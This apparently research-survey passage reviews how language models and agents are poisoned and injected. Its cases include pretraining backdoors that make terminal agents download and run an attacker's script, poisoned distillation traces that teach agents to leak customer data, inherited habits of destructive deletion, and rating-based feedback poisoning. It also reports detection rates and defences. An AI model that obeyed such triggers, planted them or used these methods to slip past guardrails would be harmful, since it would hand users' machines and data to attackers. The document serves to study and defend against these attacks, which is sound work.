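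*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) was part of that earlier evidence. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish, survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Their other attacks aimed to make a model repeat its instructions, comply with harmful requests or favour one company over another, so all of the attacks targeted the model's text output.

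Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested backdoors that affect an agent's actions. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands into a terminal, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, and so can change what the backdoor does after the model has been trained.

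The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything further.

They also tried two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitated a chat in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. To vary the setting, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write declarations on 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

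Declarations worked far better. The table shows their results after all training, measured as the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With demonstrations, the largest model reached only 3.2 per cent for the file path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than correct a false belief. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, but the gap between the two kinds of poison is large.

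Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is in any single use. A score of 92.7 per cent could reflect a success rate as low as 8 per cent per attempt, and a score of 10.5 per cent could reflect a rate as low as 0.35 per cent. But an agent with many users makes many attempts, and one success may be enough to take over somebody's machine.

Ordinary checks would not have caught the backdoor. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and after pretraining the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. After pretraining alone, they seldom produced the command even with the trigger. The backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught them the format agents use.

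The main reservation is the amount of poison used, since 0.1 per cent of this training set is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the count in Souly and colleagues' headline result. Hu and colleagues tried less poison only on the largest model and only with the rare string. In that single series of runs, success fell from 20.0 per cent of prompts at the full dose to 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents. The lower figure is still alarming for a command that can hand over control of a computer, but it does not support the idea that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable agentic backdoor. At the survival rate for comments in the simulation, planting half a million documents would take more than 12 million comments, so an attacker working at that scale would probably build websites instead.

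Graf and colleagues planted claims favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Before instruction training, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons at the highest dose, against 52.5 per cent for an unpoisoned model. After instruction training, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6, and larger models kept proportionally less of the effect than small ones. This seems to conflict with the agent experiment, in which larger models were easier to poison.

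The trigger may account for some of the difference. Clean fine-tuning affects how a model answers everyday questions, including questions about cars, but it contains almost nothing that would change the response to a rare trigger. The two studies also differ in how varied their poison was and how they measured success. Until someone tests both behaviours on the same models, it is too early to say that either size or instruction training protects against pretraining poison in general.

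The rare string shows that one attack can need both paths. The attacker plants the rule in pretraining data, then puts the string on a page that the finished agent reads. That page contains only some odd punctuation and no instructions, so a detector that searches for commands could easily miss it.

### Injections already on the web

People are already placing instructions for language models on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then checked the matches semi-manually. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Searches of two other internet databases brought the total to 15,387. These are minimums because the method misses unfamiliar wording, instructions in images and most languages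 other than English.

Site operators placed 80.6 per cent of the injections found in Common Crawl, while commenters and other users placed only 1.8 per cent. The most common aim was to spoil the output of automated readers, for instance by making them return random numbers. Thousands of other injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, source or person, and 13 were meant to steal information.

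Google also searched Common Crawl and came to a similar view. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few crude efforts at theft or destruction, but little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers have published. However, its count of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes malicious instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live pages. One gave an agent complete steps for paying $5,000 through a PayPal link, and another was meant to make a coding assistant delete files. Finding these instructions does not show that any agent followed them.

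Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials when given the page as plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when given its HTML. Plain text omits the clues that an instruction was in an invisible part of the page. Smaller models complied in 8 per cent of the plain-text trials. The test covers crude injections and a single harmless task, so it is weak evidence of how an agent with tools would respond to a carefully written attack.

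Many of these texts stay online long enough for both attacks. The researchers found copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 65.8 per cent of those copies already contained an injection. Such a page can have thousands of live readers and also appear in several successive crawls.

No study here has traced a real injection from the web into a finished training set. Scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the raw archive from which developers build datasets, and the simulation by Graf and colleagues suggests that some planted text would survive filtering. Checking open datasets for injections should be fairly easy, because anyone can search the released files for the same phrases. Only the developers can search the private datasets behind most commercial models.

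### The Pravda network and the limits of outside testing

When a chatbot repeats a planted falsehood, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it came from the training data or from a page the chatbot read while answering. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, published an audit in which leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of websites spreading pro-Kremlin material. One explanation was that the network had flooded the web to get its claims into training data. Other researchers replied that sparse search results could explain the findings. If hardly any reliable sites have written about an obscure claim, a chatbot that searches the web will find mostly the network's pages and summarise them, whatever its weights contain.

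A chatbot can give the same false answer whether it learned the claim in training or retrieved it from the web. A citation to one of the network's pages shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, but it might have given the same answer without it. Switching off web search is more informative, because a falsehood that persists must then come from the weights or from something else in the context. Even if it comes from the weights, the falsehood could have entered the training data through a different site that repeated it. Dates can settle some cases, since a claim that first appeared after a model's last training run can only have come from retrieval, but developers often don't publish the date of that run.

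The cleanest method is to train two copies of a model on data that differs only in the planted text, as Graf and colleagues did with small models. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial chatbot. The small-model results also suggest that an audit could easily overlook a real training effect. After instruction training, the planted preference amounted to 2 or 3 percentage points in the largest model, and with 300 questions the standard error is about 3 points. News claims may behave differently from opinions about cars, so these results don't settle the dispute. It would still be a mistake to treat a high rate of repetition in a chatbot with web search as evidence of poisoned weights.

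The answer matters because removing the network's sites from search results would fix a retrieval problem but would not change a model's weights.

### Whether the same words can do both jobs

The claim that the same planted text can serve both data poisoning and prompt injection is well supported for pages, since agents and crawlers read the same public web. The claim that the same wording works in both attacks is weaker, and it is weakest for the commands that make up most known injections.

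Just over half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends with a page. Software that builds a training set from page text leaves headers out. Advertisements tend to be missing from that text too. An agent that views pages in a browser may see them, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages. A command that does reach the training set probably teaches the model little about obeying it, unless the training example also shows an agent carrying it out.

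Plain claims are more likely to work both as training data and as live reading. A chatbot that finds a false statement today may repeat it in a summary, and the same sentence has a fair chance of surviving the filtering and rewriting that precede training. The declarations in the agent experiment may be just as versatile. Fake documentation that presented a command as a routine installation step taught models to run it, and a live agent following the documentation might well run it too, though Hu and colleagues did not test this.

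A single page can hold both a command aimed at today's agents and a paragraph of false documentation aimed at next year's model, so an attacker does not need one wording for both purposes. An attacker who controls the server can also send different text to different visitors. Khodayari and colleagues note that this would hide an injection from a scan of crawled pages. A developer who inspects the crawler's copy would see only the text meant for training, while agents visiting the same address would receive the command.

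## Injected instructions recorded in agents' training examples

Training a model on a web page that contains a command does little to teach it to obey the command unless the example also shows an agent obeying it. Developers can collect such examples by accident because they often train new agents on recordings of other agents at work.

### How a recording becomes a training example

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions during a task. In a web agent's trace, the contents of each page alternate with actions such as clicking a link or typing into a box. To build a small, cheap agent, a developer can have a larger model, the teacher, carry out many tasks and then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the teacher's traces.

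Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, collected web traces with a method called NNetNav, which does not need people to write the tasks:

1. Hundreds of explorer agents, each with a different personality in its instructions, wander around websites. They all run on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.
2. Every four steps, a separate Llama agent reads a summary of the trace so far and writes a goal that would explain it.
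3. Another Llama agent scores how well the trace makes sense as an attempt at that goal.
4. The developer keeps the traces with high scores and fine-tunes the student on them.

Traces of customer service work are easier to score, because software can check whether the agent changed the order correctly. To collect them, Boisvert and colleagues had one model act as the shop's agent and another play the customer. They ran each of 500 tasks ten times and kept only the successful runs.

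Fine-tuning normally teaches the student to predict the actions in a trace and not the observations. As Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, explain, the training software uses the observations as context but leaves them out of the error it tries to reduce. For a trace with observations o₁, o₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, that error is

L(w) = − Σ log p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, w)

Training changes the weights w to make every recorded action more likely in the situation where the teacher took it. If oₜ is a page with an injected instruction and aₜ carries out that instruction, training directly raises the probability of obeying it. The formula treats aₜ the same way as an action the user wanted.

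A step that follows an injected instruction can survive filtering because the filters check whether the agent completed its task. An agent might send a customer's address to an outsider and then change the order as requested, and the run would still count as a success. NNetNav's labelling might even help the attacker, since a goal written after the run can make the injected step look like part of the task.

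The attacker gains little from fooling the teacher, because it works for simulated customers or towards invented goals. The harm comes when the student later works for real people.

### Three places to plant a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues, who presented their work at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026, compared three attacks on this process:

- In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the traces, for example by posing as a data vendor.
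- In the attack through a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes weights that already contain a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes them on clean data.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker controls neither the dataset nor the weights, but plants instructions in pages or tools that the teacher uses while the developer is recording it.

They tested all three on two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service with tools for looking up and changing orders, and its retail section has 115 test tasks. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on working test websites, and the researchers used a subset of 165 tasks. They measured task success (the share of tasks the agent completed) and attack success (the share in which it took the malicious action when the trigger was present).

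The direct poisoning attack on τ-Bench added a harmless-looking privacy notice to a tool's result and followed it with an action that sent the customer's details to an outside address. On WebArena, the attack copied benign steps, hid a passage about website accessibility in the page, and replaced the agent's action with one that sent the user's goal to a remote server. The notice and the passage were the triggers, and neither contained an instruction.

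With 200 of the 4,000 τ-Bench traces poisoned (5 per cent), the attack succeeded in 47.0 per cent of cases on a student with 3 billion weights and in about 99.7 per cent on students with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Forty poisoned traces had no effect, but the success rate rose from 1.0 per cent with 80 to 97.1 per cent with 100. On WebArena, the attack had no effect with fewer than 225 poisoned steps, about 0.5 per cent of the data, and succeeded in 99.1 per cent of cases with 454. These counts are of the same order of magnitude as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor in pretraining.

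Natural-language triggers worked much better than random ones. At a 5 per cent poison rate on WebArena, a 100-token passage about accessibility activated the backdoor in 98.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.4 per cent for 100 tokens of random-looking identifiers. Raising the poison rate to 25 per cent increased the random trigger's activation rate to 59.0 per cent, but task success fell from 21.6 to 11.4 per cent. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a trigger that looks like normal text, which is also harder for a reviewer to notice.

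The backdoor could also carry over to a different kind of task. After training on retail traces, 5 per cent of them poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter student leaked data in 82.1 per cent of airline tasks when the trigger appeared, but the 3-billion-parameter student did so in only 1.0 per cent.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that monitoring performance would not reveal the attack, because poisoned students did about as well as clean ones. Their 7-billion-parameter student did somewhat worse when poisoned, though, completing 35.4 per cent of retail tasks after training with 5 per cent poisoned data, compared with 41.7 per cent after clean training. Each figure has an error of about 2.6 points. But a developer who has only the poisoned dataset has no clean student for comparison. They would see task success rise from 22.6 per cent before fine-tuning to 35.4 per cent after it, and would probably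 be satisfied with the result.

### Poisoning the pages and tools

Environment poisoning works only if the teacher follows the planted text, so that text has to be a working prompt injection. On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled a tool and used its results to instruct the agent to complete a supposed compliance step that passed on the customer's personal details. On WebArena, the attacker used hidden text to claim that the site was unavailable until the agent registered its goal with an outside service. When the teacher followed the injection and the trace passed the filters, the trace was added to the student's training set as an example of an agent following the injection.

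To test the finished student, Boisvert and colleagues put the same injection in front of it again. The table gives the results.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Share of training data poisoned | 5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
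| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The attack did not noticeably reduce the τ-Bench student's performance. The student completed 43.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 41.7 per cent for the same model after clean training, a difference within the margin of error.

### Whether this is simply prompt injection

The trigger in these tests was the injection itself, so a student that leaked data might have been following an instruction it would also have followed before fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection ("Isn't this simply prompt injection?") and answer it with the attack success rates before fine-tuning, which were 17 and 41 per cent. They conclude that environment poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. This claim is more modest than saying that poisoning plants a hidden backdoor, and it better describes what they measured.

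The paper says only that the baseline used "the student agent", presumably the Qwen and Llama models listed for this experiment, before any fine-tuning. If so, training on poisoned traces raised attack success by 83 points on τ-Bench and about 51 on WebArena.

But besides the poisoned examples, the fine-tuned student had also learned from thousands of clean traces how to use its tools, while the untrained Llama model could complete only 0.6 per cent of the web tasks. An agent that can barely operate a browser may fail to follow an injection because it gets the command wrong. Similarly, the pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted had little visible effect before clean fine-tuning. Training on clean traces could also make the student less likely to follow injections, if it taught the student to stick to the user's task.

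Training a student on clean traces and then showing it the same injection would separate these effects. Boisvert and colleagues trained students on clean τ-Bench traces but reported only the students' task performance. Without an attack success rate for those students, it is unclear how much of the 83 points came from the poison. I would be surprised if clean training explained most of them, because the directly poisoned students learned to respond to triggers that contained no instruction.

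Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, use a suitable control to test whether students pick up a teacher's habit of deleting things. They compared their students with the original model and with students whose teacher had trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion. The second comparison showed that imitating a teacher's traces could change how often a student chose destructive actions even when the teacher had no such habit. This side effect disappeared once the agents could investigate before acting, but the inherited habit remained.

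On WebArena, the planted block contained the injection followed by the harmless accessibility passage from the direct attack. A student might have learned to leak data on seeing that passage alone, but the reported evaluation inserted the injection string, so it does not show whether this happened. A further test using the passage without the injection could show whether environment poisoning creates a backdoor in the strict sense.

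### What the filters leave behind

The injected text stays in the trace, so a developer can look for it before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, over the traces from the poisoned environments.

| Guardrail model | WebArena: poisoned caught | WebArena: honest flagged | τ-Bench: poisoned caught | τ-Bench: honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
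| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

AprielGuard did best on the web data, which contained 1,242 poisoned samples. It caught 69.3 per cent of them, or about 861, which leaves 381. The paper gives 372, which would follow from a detection rate of 70 per cent. Both numbers are well above the 225 samples at which direct poisoning began to have an effect. A filter would have to catch about 82 per cent of the poisoned samples to get below that.

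It is unclear whether 381 samples would produce a dangerous student. In the direct attack, an effect first appeared at 225 samples and success was near-total at 454, so the result at 381 could fall almost anywhere in between. Those two counts were also measured with a different trigger. Training a student on the filtered web data would have answered the question, but Boisvert and colleagues did not report doing so.

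On τ-Bench, GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 20.8 per cent of 200 poisoned traces, leaving 158, which is more than the 100 that gave 97.1 per cent success in the direct attack. The detector would be a poor choice anyway, because it also flagged half of the honest traces. Addresses and card numbers, which are routine in customer service, triggered it. It also often flagged the wrong step of a poisoned trace, which the researchers counted as a miss, so a developer who discarded every flagged trace would remove more than 42 poisoned ones, but would also lose half the honest data.

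AprielGuard caught only 3.2 per cent of the directly poisoned web samples, which contained no injected instruction. Environment poisoning therefore leaves more evidence than direct poisoning, at least for one detector. The other three detectors did not benefit from this evidence, and Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injection had effectively jailbroken some of them. Detection may also be harder for developers in practice, because the experiment used one fixed string on each benchmark, which a simple search for long passages repeated across traces would probably have found. An attacker could defeat that search by rewording the injection on every page, though the student might then learn less from each example.

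A developer who finds an injection should delete both the injected text and the malicious action that followed it. Deleting only the text would leave an example in which the agent leaks data for no visible reason, and the student model could learn to associate the leak with whatever else was on the page.

Checks on the finished agent gave mixed results. On WebArena, two guardrail models that could halt a task reduced a direct attack's success rate only from 100 per cent to about 94 or 95 per cent. GPT-5 mini, asked to judge each action, caught every malicious one on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89 per cent of harmless actions. Sending data to an outside address can be a normal part of an agent's work, so a judge needs access to the user's request.

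### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors in experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. They used the backdoored base models, which they had made by direct poisoning at rates of 50 per cent on τ-Bench and 25 per cent on WebArena. They fine-tuned the τ-Bench models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, and attack success stayed above 90 per cent. For WebArena, they fine-tuned on the clean version of the poisoned dataset, and attack success stayed at 100 per cent.

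The clean fine-tuning in the τ-Bench test was mild. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-tenth of that used to plant the backdoor, and ran for two passes through the data instead of five. Only 70 of the clean examples came from τ-Bench itself. The WebArena result is stronger evidence because the clean data closely matched the original training, but none of the clean examples contained the trigger. A student poisoned at 2.3 or 5 per cent through its environment might also lose the behaviour more easily than these heavily poisoned models.

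They also tried Watch the Weights, a method that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model and flags inputs that activate them unusually strongly. It caught every attack. It also flagged 97 per cent of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena samples, because the clean data used to define normal behaviour did not match the agent's actual work.

Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers often use after fine-tuning. They argue that reinforcement learning would be unlikely to remove a backdoor if the reward depended only on the outcome, and might strengthen it. An agent that leaked a customer's address and then completed the order would earn the same reward as one that completed it without the leak. They propose that future work try rewarding individual steps, which would help only if the scorer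 recognised the bad step.

Syros and colleagues found that a backdoor in coding agents survived reinforcement learning, with attack success of up to 96.2 per cent. However, the attacker ran the reinforcement learning, to repair the damage that poisoned fine-tuning had done to the model's programming ability. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a backdoor would survive a victim's own training.

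### How much poison an attacker could get recorded

The number of poisoned examples that reach a student depends on how often the teacher meets the injection, how often it obeys, and how many of the resulting traces pass the filters:

poisoned examples = exposures × P(teacher obeys) × P(trace passes the filters)

Suppose an attacker needs 225 examples and half of the successful injections pass the filters. The teacher must then encounter the injection 1,125 times if it obeys 40 per cent of the time, or 45,000 times if it obeys 1 per cent of the time. The web dataset in the experiment must have held about 54,000 samples, since 1,242 of them made up 2.3 per cent. At the lower rate, the injection would therefore have to be on most of the pages the teacher visited.

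The web teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. A teacher that resists injection better would produce fewer poisoned traces, and the calculation shows that using one could protect the student more than a mediocre filter does.

Injections are also far rarer on the open web than they were in the experiment. Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 injected pages per million in a public web archive. At that rate, an agent visiting 54,000 random pages would encounter about 0.4 injections on average, and the injections would come from different people with different aims. However, agents do not choose pages at random, and a single popular site could appear in many traces. The τ-Bench version needs no web pages, because whoever controls a tool that the teacher calls regularly can put an injection in as many of its results as they like.

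Even after training, the trigger still has to appear in the student's input. An attacker who relied on the injection string would have to plant it once for the teacher and again wherever the student is deployed. In return, an instruction that used to fail most of the time now nearly always succeeds.

*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduced the attacker's need to plant triggers by using ones that the environment already contained. Its shopping agent began to misbehave after a rare word in the user's request, and continued only if it then found certain words on the shop's pages in the right order. The attack succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. However, the attacker controlled the whole training process and still had to get the first trigger into the user's request.

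### Evidence from other poisoned traces

None of these other experiments repeats the environment attack on a language model. Li and colleagues describe the attack as a shift from direct to "environment-mediated poisoning" and consider effective defences an open problem. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences for agents focus on injection, with less attention to poisoning. The closest parallel is *Fox in the Henhouse*, which poisoned reinforcement learning solely through an outside agent's legitimate interactions with the environment. Corrupting 3 per cent of the data gave a peak attack success rate above 90 per cent. This supports the idea that an attacker does not need direct access to the dataset, but the experiment did not involve a teacher obeying injected text.

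*Kerkoporta* suggests that stronger students may be harder to poison than the ones in *Malice in Agentland*, whose environment tests covered only models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Syros and colleagues worked with recent models that write out their reasoning before acting. Poisoned fine-tuning alone made these models worse at programming, which a developer might notice. The attack also almost always failed unless the poisoned traces included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger and announced the malicious action. A teacher that follows an injected instruction might write such reasoning without being asked, since it would explain why it was about to comply, but nobody has tested whether that is enough.

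### Compromised teachers

In environment poisoning, the teacher's weights are not compromised, so discarding the traces in which the injection succeeded should remove most of the danger. This no longer holds if the teacher was itself poisoned as a student in an earlier round of training.

Dang and colleagues gave a teacher model a strong tendency to delete things and had it produce 400 traces of safe tasks, such as reading files. They discarded every trace that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, such as "remove" and "wipe", and trained a student model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student's first real action was destructive in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across training runs. When the agents' actions were executed, 33.9 per cent of the student's attempts irreversibly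 destroyed something, compared with 6.4 per cent of the original model's.

Auditing the traces with a language model did not prevent the transfer either. However, the filter kept only 64 to 245 of the biased teacher's 400 traces, while it kept nearly all of the control teachers' traces. A developer would have good reason to distrust a teacher if more than a third of its traces for harmless tasks failed a check for deletion.

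Backdoors can also pass from a teacher model to its student. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts at a task and the teacher's predictions guide its corrections. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes an attack in which the student inherits a backdoor this way. The trigger appears in only a tiny part of the training data, and the attacker does not have to control the student's training or supply malicious answers directly.

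### Training on injections to resist them

Developers can use the same kind of recording to make agents safer. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts with clean expert traces and inserts injections at varying points, but keeps the expert's correct actions as the ones to imitate. *RAISED* (2026) does something similar without an outside expert. A frozen copy of the model reads the clean trace, the student reads the same trace with injections added to the tool results, and training pushes the student's predictions towards those of the frozen copy. If c is the clean context, d the injection, w the original weights and w′ the new ones, the aim is

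p(a | c + d, w′) ≈ p(a | c, w)

so that the student acts as though the injection were not there. Environment poisoning trains on the same input, c + d, but with the attacker's chosen action as the target. A developer therefore can't judge a trace by whether it contains an injection, and has to check what the agent did next.

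## User prompts and ratings that become training data

To poison an agent's traces, an attacker has to place text where the agent will read it while a developer is recording the agent. A chatbot's users can poison training data more easily if the provider trains on their conversations or ratings. Email providers faced the same risk years earlier, because a spam filter has to keep learning from new mail, and spammers write much of that mail.

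### Spam filters that trained on spam

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained it periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff received. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores to classify a message. The attacker sent spam full of ordinary words. When the filter trained on these messages, it raised those words' spam scores and began to block legitimate mail. The attacker did not have to mislabel anything, since the messages really were spam.

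In the simplest version of the attack, each message contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. About 100 of these messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The 1 per cent poison rate understates the size of the attack because the messages were so long. At a rate of 2 per cent, the attack messages contained about seven times as many words as the original training mail.

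Another version targeted a single future email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. If the attacker could guess half of the words in that email, sending 100 messages to a mailbox of 5,000 messages made the filter misclassify the email 32 per cent of the time. Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measured how each new message affected the filter's accuracy and rejected the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it could not identify the targeted messages because they would cause harm only when the targeted email arrived.

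*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers trying to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, although Bursztein gives no measure of their effect. He recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute and comparing every new filter with the previous one. He also suggests requiring a new filter to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages correctly before it goes live.

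### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and suspended it soon afterwards because users had got it to post racist and sexual messages. There is less evidence that Tay learned this behaviour from its users than you would expect from how often people cite it as an example.

Many of Tay's worst posts involved no learning. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, users exploited the bot's ability to repeat what they told it to say. In today's terms for language models, that is closer to direct prompt injection than to data poisoning, since the offensive text was in the context and Tay copied it. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that analysed the incident that month, argued that the root cause was poor software testing, not corruption by trolls.

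Some of Tay's posts were not repetitions. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) called some of the responses "organic" and quoted a Microsoft executive who blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" on an undisclosed vulnerability. The AI Incident Database says that Tay absorbed language from the trolls and repeated it unprompted. In its example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and got an answer about Hitler.

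That answer shows that Tay could be offensive without being told what to say, but it does not show where Tay learned this. Exploring Possibility Space links to another analysis arguing that Tay was toxic before its public release because Microsoft had filtered its original training data badly. The AI Incident Database says Microsoft built in the function that repeated users' words, while Wikipedia says it is not publicly known whether the function was built in or learned. The posts that are easiest to explain needed no training, and although Tay may well have learned something from its users, the public record does not establish that it did.

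### Rating a false answer up

In feedback poisoning, users plant behaviour in a model through ordinary prompts and ratings that it is later trained on. Collecting ratings seems safer than training on everything users type, because the model writes the answers and users can only approve or disapprove of them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used feedback poisoning to get around this restriction.

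Their attacker wants other users to hear that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, which is untrue. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker asks the model to toss an imaginary coin and give the false statement for one result and an ordinary answer for the other.
2. The attacker rates the false statement up when it appears, and the ordinary answer down.
3. The provider collects these ratings together with those of other users and trains the model on them.
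4. Another user asks what a wag is, with no mention of a coin, and may get the false answer.

In most of the experiments, training used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, let f be 1 if the user rated the answer up and −1 if the user rated it down. KTO compares the current weights, w, with the weights before training, w₀:

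r(x, y) = log [ p(y | x, w) / p(y | x, w₀) ]

This quantity is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Training then tries to reduce the average, over all the rated answers, of

1 − σ( f β [ r(x, y) − z(x) ] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and z(x) measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in r. Training reduces the loss by making answers that users liked more likely and answers they disliked less likely, whether or not those answers are true.

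### Why the model has to be uncertain

The coin toss matters because a rating changes the model little if the model was already certain to give that answer to that prompt. Ordering the model to state the falsehood and then rating it up would therefore have little effect.

Suppose the prompt leaves only two possible answers, and the model gives the false one with probability p. Write p as σ(s), where s is the model's underlying score for the false answer. The slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p, so an upvote pushes the score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The false answer appears in a share p of the attempts, so on average

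push per attempt ∝ p(1 − p)

This product is greatest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. When p is 0.99, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. It is also tiny when p is close to zero, because the model hardly ever produces the false answer and the attacker rarely has one to rate up. Voting down the true answer has an effect of the same size. The repeat-after-me trick used on Tay would therefore be a poor way to poison a model through ratings, because a model that follows the instruction repeats the words with near certainty.

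The balance between the two answers explains the choice of the best prompts better than the starting value of r does. Hillel and colleagues also describe these prompts as those for which r is near zero at the start, but w equals w₀ before the first update, so r is then zero for every answer to every prompt.

Real models do come close to a fair coin. The *LLM Hypnosis* workshop poster reports that GPT-5 produced the false answer in 43 per cent of attempts, Qwen 2.5 in 47 per cent, and Zephyr-7B, the open model used for the main results, in 68 per cent. Even at 68 per cent, p(1 − p) is 0.22, close to its maximum of 0.25. The researchers tested GPT-5 only on this first step and did not train it, so the result shows that a stronger model will follow the prompt, but not that ratings could poison it.

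### How far the falsehood spread

In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned. The rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. They gave the trained model questions with two possible answers, one poisoned and one ordinary, and counted how often it preferred the poisoned one.

| Attack | Poisoned answer preferred |
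|---|---|
| None | about 5% |
| Coin toss alone | 51% |
| Coin toss followed by the target question | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

Adding the question helped, presumably because it made the attacker's prompt more like an ordinary user's. In the last row, the attacker could write training examples freely, pairing the plain question with the false answer. Rating the model's own output was therefore about two-thirds as effective as writing the same share of the data directly. Even with direct access, the attack only lowered the model's score on a small test of general knowledge from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.

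Adding clean data weakened the attack only slowly. With 1,000 poisoned examples, it succeeded 85 per cent of the time when there were 2,000 clean examples and 73 per cent when there were 10,000. The poisoned share of the data fell from a third to about 9 per cent. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though success did fall by 12 points. These two tests don't show how well 1,000 poisoned ratings would work among the millions that a popular chatbot might collect.

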